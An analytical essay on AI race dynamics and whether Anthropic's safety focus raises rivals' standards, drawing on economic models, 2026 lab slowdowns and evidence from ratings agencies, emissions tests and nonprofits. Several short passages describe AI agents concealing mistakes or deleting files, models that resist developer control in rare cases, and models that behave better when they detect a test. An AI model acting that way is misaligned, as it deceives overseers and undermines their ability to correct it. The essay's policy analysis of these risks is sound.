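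When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends. It goes no further than the point where, if the rival's technology stood still, the gain from another month would equal the risk. If one firm stops there, its rival is alone in the race, has more to lose than to gain from continuing, and stops as well. The first firm can predict this, so it can stop safely. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two firms. But the leading firm always goes at least as far as it would have gone if its competitor had never developed anything.

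The result changes when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops may spend a long time falling behind while its rival, unaware, keeps increasing the danger. If the average delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would have preferred to stop together. If the delay is shorter, both firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the safe stopping point. Given a technical condition on profits, the average overshoot shrinks in proportion to the delay.

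Trust matters too. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that will never stop, and they look at a situation where it would already be best for both to stop at once:

- When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and both outcomes are equilibria.
- When trust is high, two sane firms will almost certainly stop. The chance that they race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is crazy, so halving those odds cuts it to about a quarter.

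At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse. When a firm learns slowly whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof means a long period of dangerous development, so the firm may prefer to stop without proof. Faster monitoring shortens that period, which tempts each firm to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. If both do this, neither stops first, and the equilibrium in which both stop at once disappears. It returns when monitoring is so fast that one firm's stop quickly persuades its rival to stop too.

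A careful lab that is not in the lead can do less to reduce danger in this model than in Gan's. Here, only the leader's technology creates danger, so a follower that stops doesn't reduce it unless the leader stops too. Gan counts danger from every lab, so one lab's restraint helps even when its rivals barely react. The better assumption depends on the kind of danger. Criminals could misuse a powerful model from any lab that fails to guard it, but an AI that nobody can control would probably appear first at the most advanced lab.

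A safety-focused lab might still help if its competitors believe it would stop. But the trust must be mutual, and founders who started a company because they distrusted the existing ones may think their rivals are the type that never stops.

In 2026, people at frontier AI companies showed some public signs of willingness to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), when Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

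In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a statement like this changes nothing unless it makes firms trust one another more or makes it easier to see who has stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about some earlier, temporary changes of pace at Anthropic. He called them a good first step but said the industry needed to slow down in a predictable and verifiable way. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. If these evaluators can confirm to other labs that Anthropic has slowed down, they would shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

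### How Anthropic has used its lead

A lab that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind, so one argument for a safety-focused leader is that it can use that time to work on safety. The pseudonymous critic CA23 thinks this is Anthropic's real plan (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that it will then pause and use up its lead doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

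In 2026 Anthropic publicly slowed down at least twice. It withheld its Mythos models from general release from February to June. Four months is a long time in this industry to keep a product from paying customers, and the delay gave competitors a chance to catch up.

However, a lab that holds back a release does not necessarily slow development. It can keep a finished model from the public and still use it to write code and run experiments. The lab loses sales, but in Gan's terms it uses less computing power on customers and can use as much as before, or more, on capability research. Holding back a release can therefore protect the public from misuse without slowing the race.

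It is also hard to tell how rivals responded to Anthropic's choice. Parekh writes that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. What the labs did after that reflects the government's decisions as well as Anthropic's example.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of development, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files needed to run a copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance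 the frontier to safety work.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan borrowed, estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model makes this figure slightly too low.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run amounts to a delay of only a few days because its research did not stop. Its staff can keep developing better methods with existing models, then use those methods in the eventual run. Similarly, in Gan's model, a lab that halves its capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens its takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22, because computing power keeps growing.

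Amodei made another commitment on the same day. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. He called this an experiment, and he wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. These estimates all use models from the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
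|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months later (60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60–90 days) | 126 days later |

The first two columns come from Lifland and assume that the waits continue throughout the takeoff period. The last comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that a wait delays progress so little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

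Even the longer wait is much shorter than Amodei's own target. Gould and Bostock quote his September essay, where he wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he judged that the new commitments would slow the car to about 85 km/h.

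The forecasts measure only lost time, so they leave out other benefits the training delay might have. Better security could stop a rival or a foreign government from stealing a model and immediately catching up. A hundred more people working on safety could make the next model less dangerous, whenever it arrives. But the delay is due to last until January, so it is too early to know whether it has improved security or alignment.

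### How much lead there is to spend

Amodei describes giving up six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 expects Anthropic's own lead to be less than a month when the time comes to use it.

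If CA23 is right that the delay sets Anthropic back six weeks, the company has already given up more than its whole lead. If Lifland's estimate is right, it has given up two or three days. Under Gan's formula, finishing six weeks after two equal rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%, while finishing three days late lowers it by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Amodei can't easily claim both that the delay is a big sacrifice for Anthropic and that it leaves the company's research almost undisturbed.

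Lifland's more basic objection is that no American lab has a large enough lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and believes that the right choices could make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how difficult alignment is, so no estimate of the lead can settle the disagreement.

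Amodei also says that his race to the top relies on the pull of talent, customers and publicity to spread good practices, not on completing a safe AI before somebody else completes a dangerous one. He says this pull still has some effect, though a weaker one, when a company is not in the lead.

That reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic's lead is too short to be useful, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic needs to stay in front. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low in his view and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second place.

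In Gan's figures, the lab that cut its capability research to 10% finished almost ten months after its rivals with hardly any loss of expected value, which gives some idea of how much further back a careful lab could stay. Amodei could reply that a lab ten months behind would attract fewer of the researchers and customers whose choices put pressure on other companies. Nobody has measured how quickly that influence fades.

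## What new competitors did to standards in other industries

Amodei expects customers, talent and publicity to push other labs to copy a careful one. Economists have looked for similar effects in older industries by measuring how standards changed when a new competitor grew or when more of the firms in a market were nonprofits. Standards fell in some industries and rose in others, depending largely on what customers wanted and who was harmed by giving it to them.

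### Competitors that lowered standards

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower usually pays for it and wants it to be high. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business, and many regulators and politicians believed that more competition would improve ratings. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

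Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave where Fitch was strong and where it was weak. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share was associated with higher ratings from Moody's and S&P, equivalent to a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. When the comparison followed the same firms over time, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine.

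The ratings also became less useful for predicting defaults. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated relatively safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. An accurate but low rating annoys the client who pays for it, but it builds a reputation that brings the agency business for years. If a rival is likely to take some of that business, the agency is more tempted to please today's client. In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, a team that is less likely to win similarly has less reason to be careful.

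The study's main weakness is that Fitch did not expand at random and might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tested several such possibilities. If Fitch had grown fastest where defaults were unusually hard to predict, for example, company accounts should also have predicted defaults badly in those industries, but they did not. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the data with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Whether Fitch's growth inflated ratings is still in dispute.

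Other studies of rating agencies are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's became more generous after Fitch gained market share, but stricter after DBRS, a smaller agency, did, even though DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, previously the only agency in that market. They suggest that reputation works best when there is a modest amount of competition. If so, adding a second competitor might raise standards even if adding a third or fourth would lower them.

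The evidence from vehicle inspections is stronger. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. Most drivers want to pass. A garage that fails a car risks losing years of repair work, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 New York garages between 2007 and 2010. About 7% of cars failed. With full controls for the car and the neighbourhood, each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points (0.07 to 0.12 with fewer controls or none). This means that about one more car passed for every hundred that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby rival had roughly three times this effect, and the pass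 rate kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from the pass rates rather than observing it directly, and districts with many garages may differ from those with few in ways their controls miss. But two other findings fit cheating well. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Extra competition also had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, because a rule change made their test harder to manipulate.

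New garages responded about four times as strongly to each nearby rival as established ones did. However, a new garage with no rivals nearby was stricter than an established one, with a pass rate about one percentage point lower. On these figures, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby.

Sweden had a similar experience after it opened vehicle inspection to competition. Parliament had expected high standards of road safety and environmental control to continue, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, by Habte and Holm, studied 22.5 million inspections from 2010 to 2015 and found that stations with more competition were more lenient. Its statistical methods were designed to account for stations choosing where to open.

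A stricter rule does not necessarily solve the problem. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

### Nonprofits among commercial rivals

A nonprofit nursing home is a closer comparison for a safety-focused lab than Fitch or the new garages, which did not set out to improve their industries. It competes with commercial firms but has no owners to whom it can pay profits. Grabowski and Hirth (2003), in *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes*, compared American markets with different shares of nonprofit homes. A higher nonprofit share improved the quality of the for-profit homes and of the market as a whole.

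Nonprofits may be more common in places where care is good for other reasons. To account for this, Grabowski and Hirth used instrumental variables, a method that relies on factors that affect the nonprofit share. The result is reliable only if those factors have no other effect on quality, which nobody can fully test.

Hirth had earlier proposed a theory of how nonprofits could have this effect. Families who know they can't judge a nursing home's quality well may choose a nonprofit because it has less to gain from exploiting their ignorance. Bad for-profit homes that charge the same prices as good ones then lose the customers they depended on. With enough nonprofits in the market, the quality gap between the two kinds of home can disappear. But if people who care only about money also set up nonprofits, the nonprofit label becomes a less reliable guide and the effect weakens.

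A safety-focused lab could work the same way if customers trusted it because of its mission and careless labs could not easily imitate that mission. Even then, Grabowski and Hirth's result concerns the combined share of all nonprofits in a market, so it doesn't show that a single mission-driven firm can change how its rivals behave.

Among hospitals, for-profits influenced nonprofits more than the reverse. *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) studied American city hospitals from 1988 to 2005 and compared nonprofits in markets with many for-profits to nonprofits in other markets. Those in markets with many for-profits were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery, which is profitable. They were 6.0 points less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care and 5.9 points less likely to offer HIV/AIDS treatment, both of which tend to lose money.

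Home health care is especially informative because its profitability changed. From 1993 to 1997, when it was most profitable, nonprofits were more likely to offer it if they had many for-profit competitors. The difference disappeared after 1998, when the service was less profitable.

These nonprofits behaved more like businesses without changing owners or abandoning their missions. Horwitz and Nichols suggest that for-profit hospitals attract many of the profitable patients. A nonprofit would then lose money if it kept its old mix of services, so it adds profitable services and drops unprofitable ones. The for-profit hospitals showed no consistent response to the share of nonprofits around them.

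Horwitz and Nichols acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, because for-profit hospitals may choose cities that differ in other ways. When they looked only at changes within the same cities over time, the pattern was similar but almost none of the results were statistically significant, perhaps because the mix of hospitals in a city changes slowly. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) reports the same pattern in rural areas. Rural nonprofits were still more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and they reacted less when a service became more or less profitable. The nonprofits' mission still made a difference, but a smaller one where they had many for-profit competitors.

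Kessler and McClellan (2002) found that hospital spending on elderly heart patients was about 2% lower in areas with for-profit hospitals, while the patients' health was almost the same. Everyone may gain if a nonprofit copies a commercial rival's efficiency, but psychiatric patients do not gain if the nonprofit also copies the rival's choice of services.

Nursing homes can also influence each other for the worse. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016) studied how homes billed Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Nonprofits were less likely to place patients in the categories with the highest payments, but where for-profits dominated a market, both kinds of home used those categories more often. So for-profits influence nonprofits' billing, which is mostly between the home and the government, even though nonprofits can improve their rivals' care, which families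 try to judge.

### Who wants quality, who can see it and who suffers without it

Much of the difference between these industries comes from whether buyers want the quality enough to pay for it, can tell whether it is there, and suffer if it is missing.

| Quality | Does the buyer want it? | Can the buyer see it? | Who suffers without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate credit ratings | Often not, because the borrower pays and prefers a high rating | Investors may learn only years later | Mostly investors | Worse as Fitch grew, but disputed |
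| Strict emissions tests | No, if the car might fail | Yes | People who breathe the air | More lenient with more garages |
| Good nursing-home care | Yes | With difficulty | The resident | Better for-profit homes where nonprofits were common |
| Unprofitable hospital services | Patients do, but the payment is too low | Usually | The patient | Nonprofits offered fewer where for-profits were common |

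In the emissions market, customers could see how strict each garage was and used this to avoid the strict ones. Better information for buyers therefore raises standards only when buyers want high standards. The hospital patients wanted the missing services and suffered without them, but hospitals still did not provide them when nobody paid enough to cover the cost.

Becker and Milbourn draw a similar contrast between rating agencies and the analysts who recommend shares. Competition seems to make share analysts more accurate. The investors who use their recommendations pay for them, at least indirectly, and soon discover whether a short-term forecast was right. A company may not have to repay a bond for 10 or 20 years, so a bad rating can go unnoticed for much longer.

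These questions are a rough guide, because they come from a few industries whose results were already known. They also don't explain why a second rating agency improved the ratings of insurance companies while a third may have made corporate ratings worse. The number of existing competitors seems to matter too, and frontier AI already has several.

### AI products, one hazard at a time

Ordinary competition deals with unreliable models better than with other AI hazards. A company whose AI agent writes faulty code or invents a legal precedent pays for the damage and wants the problem fixed. It can often see the fault too, although a mistake in medical or financial advice may take months to emerge. Labs therefore have good commercial reasons to compete on reliability, whether or not one of them has a safety mission. A safety-focused lab deserves little credit if its rivals' models become more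 reliable, unless its methods helped them improve sooner.

Leaks of customer data are more like bad care in a nursing home. Customers suffer when their data gets out, but they can't easily inspect a lab's security. A lab with a reputation for caution might win their business, which would give rivals a reason to improve. A large company can also demand an audit before signing a contract, which few families can ask of a nursing home.

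Flattery is harder to correct through competition. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad business plan may prefer at the time to hear that it is brilliant, and may not recognise the flattery, even though they will suffer if the plan fails. A lab that makes its model more candid could lose such users to a more agreeable competitor. An employer that buys AI for its staff has more reason to want candour, because it loses money when a plan fails.

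Misuse resembles the emissions test. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon looks for weak safeguards, and the victim is usually a stranger. Honest customers don't want to harm anyone, but like New York's drivers, they see the inconvenience of strictness to themselves much more easily than the benefit to others. They notice when a safeguard wrongly refuses a harmless request, but rarely notice the attacks it prevents.

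A customer may also be one of the victims. A bank, for example, has good reason to fear AI-assisted theft, but buying from the most careful lab does not protect it from a thief who uses another lab's model. For misuse, the third question therefore has to be narrowed slightly, to whether a customer's choice of product changes the harm that customer suffers. For most misuse, the choice makes little difference.

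Customers can see only the less serious part of the loss-of-control problem. They complain when an agent deletes files without permission or conceals a mistake, and a lab that wants to keep its customers will try to stop this behaviour. The methods it develops could also help with more dangerous systems, but the lab could equally learn to remove the behaviour that customers notice and leave the cause in place.

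Customers have no reason to complain about a model that works well in ordinary use but would resist its developer's control in rare circumstances. If it caused a catastrophe, they would suffer along with everyone else, but one customer's decision to buy elsewhere would barely change the chance of that happening. The feedback is even worse than for a 20-year bond. Customers can leave a rating agency after it misjudges a borrower, but there may be no customers left after a lab loses control of a very powerful system.

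Customers also have no influence over a model that a lab uses only for its own research. When they do influence a lab's speed, they mostly want better models sooner.

A new lab is therefore unlikely to raise standards for preventing misuse and loss of control just by competing for the same customers. It would have to change what those customers demand or influence rivals in some other way.

Tests that are hard to manipulate could help, because they make it harder for a lab to win customers by being lenient. In New York, extra garages made almost no difference to the newer cars. In the study of government ratings, pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business. For AI, an outside organisation could test how well each model resists misuse, and a law could stop the sale of models that fail.

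Testing for loss of control is harder. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that inferred when a car was being tested in a laboratory and made it run differently, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. An AI model that recognises a test could also behave better than in normal use, even if its developers didn't intend this.

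## How a safety-focused lab could raise its rivals' standards

Customers alone are unlikely to make labs more careful about misuse or loss of control, so Amodei's race to the top also depends on other pressures. Amodei expects rivals to adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. He thinks responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages other companies to match those practices, and that detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the industry. Anthropic also argues for laws that would bind everyone. Amodei calls some of these pressures "market-like forces" and says people underestimate them because they work through many separate decisions.

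For any of this to count in Anthropic's favour, it has to lead a rival to do something it would not have done anyway.

### Recruits

Amodei's most specific evidence is about hiring. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

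Recruits who care about safety could plausibly push rivals to adopt a safety-focused lab's practices, because several labs want the same few researchers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a practice would cost a rival $20 million a year, and that without it the rival loses four recruits, each worth $6 million a year more than the next-best candidate. Adopting the practice would save the rival $24 million a year, more than the practice costs. If only two recruits cared, it would save $12 million, and the rival would lose money by adopting it. The rival could also offer higher salaries instead, which may be cheaper if candidates care only a little about the practice. Pressure from recruits should therefore work best for inexpensive practices, such as publishing a safety policy, and much less well for slowing down, which could make a lab lose its place in the race.

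Many people in the industry do care about safety, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* showed. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the rivals in this account, so outsiders can't check whether any company adopted something or merely asked about it. The most safety-minded candidates might also all end up at Anthropic, which would leave its rivals with fewer employees who press for safety.

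### Customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider pays nothing for the accident, but it can charge more for a safer model.

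The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and the firms compete for customers. Competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. The provider also does more safety training when it supplies more firms, since it pays for an improvement once and can charge all of them for it.

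The size of this effect depends on how useful the provider's training is to each firm. Suppose the provider charges a subscription, and the value of its training to a firm grows with the square root of the number of examples, so that 100 of the provider's examples are worth as much as 10 of the firm's own. As long as the firms still do some training themselves, doubling the number of firms roughly quadruples the provider's safety training. But the provider keeps only part of the gain it creates, so if the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, it does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry as a whole.

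Some kinds of competition can reduce safety. If firms' products become more alike, their profits shrink, and a provider that charges by usage then invests less in safety. When there are only a few firms, adding another can also make the finished products less safe.

Tsoy's main model has a single provider and leaves out catastrophic risks. It helps explain why labs compete on reliability, but not how a careful lab would change its rivals' behavior. That would require customers to compare labs and choose the more careful one.

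The evidence on whether customers reward safety limits is mixed. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to relax its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" when it refused. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* relays a report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the refusal. The public therefore appears to have rewarded Anthropic for limits that a large customer punished.

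*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. A rival that wins customers this way has a reason to keep its own safeguards weaker.

### Published methods and risk reports

Publishing a safety method can help even if rivals feel no pressure from customers or recruits, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. One method that spread is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding patterns inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic published an influential study of it in October 2023. By the following summer, OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind had released a large collection of them for its own models. But a separate group had published similar work a few weeks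 before Anthropic, so the other labs might well have adopted the method without Anthropic's study.

Methods also spread between labs before Anthropic existed. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Chatbot developers later adopted it widely, largely because it made their models more useful. Rivals have much less reason to copy a method that makes a model safer but slower or more expensive.

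Risk reports work differently, because they are meant for people outside the labs. They are useful only if they are candid and some of their readers can act on them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that covered, among other things, the danger of AI automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed the report's treatment of this danger in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

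This disagreement is useful, and outsiders could not have followed it if Anthropic had kept its report private. But METR can only publish its opinion. Unless a regulator, investor or customer acts on that opinion, Anthropic and any rival that publishes less can carry on as before.

### How frontier safety policies spread

The practice that Anthropic's supporters most often credit it with spreading is the frontier safety policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and committed the company to stronger safeguards at higher levels. Other companies and governments soon did related things:

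| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July to September 2023 | Fifteen American companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Leading labs publish accounts of their safety practices at the UK government's request, before its AI summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
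| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish such policies |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish policies or drafts as the Seoul deadline arrives |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it |

The three companies' safety policies have a lot in common. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" all trigger stricter safety requirements. Each company also named the people or bodies who would decide, and promised to withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards.

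Dubach points out that the companies may have developed similar policies in parallel because they faced similar pressure from regulators, even though the result looks like imitation. The dates support this explanation well. Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit, and four other companies published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline agreed there. If they had mainly been following Anthropic's example, they would have had no particular reason to all wait until then.

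Government pressure also began before Anthropic's policy. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes President Biden's executive order as building on the first White House commitments, made in July 2023. The July 2023 commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, but not a policy tying the results to specific safeguards.

METR, then called ARC Evals, also helped to develop the idea of such a policy, and published its own case for it in the same month as Anthropic. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and her team had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. People at the leading labs were already discussing the same problems with many of the same outsiders, so OpenAI could have got the idea directly from METR.

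But government pressure and Anthropic's example are partly connected. The UK government gave the labs a list of practices to report on, and the first was "responsible capability scaling", which is very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. A government can more easily ask companies for something when one of them has already done it. Legislators also face less opposition to making a practice compulsory once several companies have adopted it.

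Most likely, Anthropic made the idea concrete and brought it forward by some months, while the summits did more to get the slower companies to publish anything. If Anthropic had not existed, METR might have persuaded OpenAI or Google DeepMind to go first. Anthropic therefore probably deserves real credit for the spread of these policies, but for much less than all of it.

The policies have had some effect on how labs release models. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July, applying rules it had adopted a year and a half earlier. Any influence from Anthropic would therefore have come mainly through those rules.

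SB 53 now makes it harder for a large developer to drop its safety policy quietly. The developer must follow the policy it has published and explain any important change. But the law lets each company choose its own safeguards, so a company with a weak policy can still comply.

### Clauses that match a rival's lower standards

Frontier safety policies can also spread lower standards. By October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

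Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the danger had really changed. It also said it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

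Judging only by timing, the evidence that rivals copied this clause from Anthropic is about as good as the evidence that they copied the policy itself. The same doubts apply to both. Each company had its own commercial reason to want a way out of its commitments, and may not have needed an example. Anthropic has since gone further and removed its commitment to pause.

The argument for the clauses is fairly strong in the case of misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a careless lab, strict safeguards at the other labs prevent less harm, although they still matter if the careless lab's model is less capable or harder to obtain.

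The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because every lab's model is a separate source of danger, and one lab's precautions still reduce the overall risk when another lab is reckless. Suppose three labs each have a 2% chance of losing control of a model, and a fourth, reckless lab has a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one lab loses control is about 15%. If the three careful labs become as reckless as the fourth, it rises to about 34%.

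Mengesha approves of rules that state in advance how a lab will respond to others, but objects that Anthropic's clause only loosens the company's commitments. A lab could instead promise to adopt a costly safeguard as soon as its main rivals do. The promise would carry little risk for the lab, and its rivals would know that adopting the safeguard themselves would not leave them at a disadvantage.

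### Comparative safety scores

If Anthropic has been raising its rivals' standards, those standards should be getting closer to its own. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, offers a rough check. For each edition, a panel of outside experts grades companies on their safety practices, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
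|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |

Anthropic had the highest overall score each time, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind narrowed the gap. In December 2025, xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies were still in the D range. So Anthropic's two closest competitors improved most, as one would expect if labs copy practices to compete for the same staff and customers.

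The grades are weak evidence for this, though. The institute changed its indicators between editions, and the improvement coincided with the Seoul deadline and the campaign for SB 53. Companies also earn credit for disclosing what they do, so a grade can rise without the models becoming safer. No company scored above a D in either 2025 edition for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. That category addresses the danger that most worries Anthropic's founders, and the index's leader scored barely higher in it than the other companies.

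The Future of Life Institute has its own position in this dispute. It organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, and it still campaigns for much stricter limits on AI than any of these companies accept.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its rivals and asked governments to require them to do the same.

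Anthropic kept the promise quickly. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work, and that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, were also serving as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and office space. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

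A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. METR had also disclosed that some of its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that hosted some of them. Gyges thinks financial auditing rules would probably have disqualified METR. The comparison with banking does make Anthropic look more closely supervised than it is, because a bank can't send its government supervisors away.

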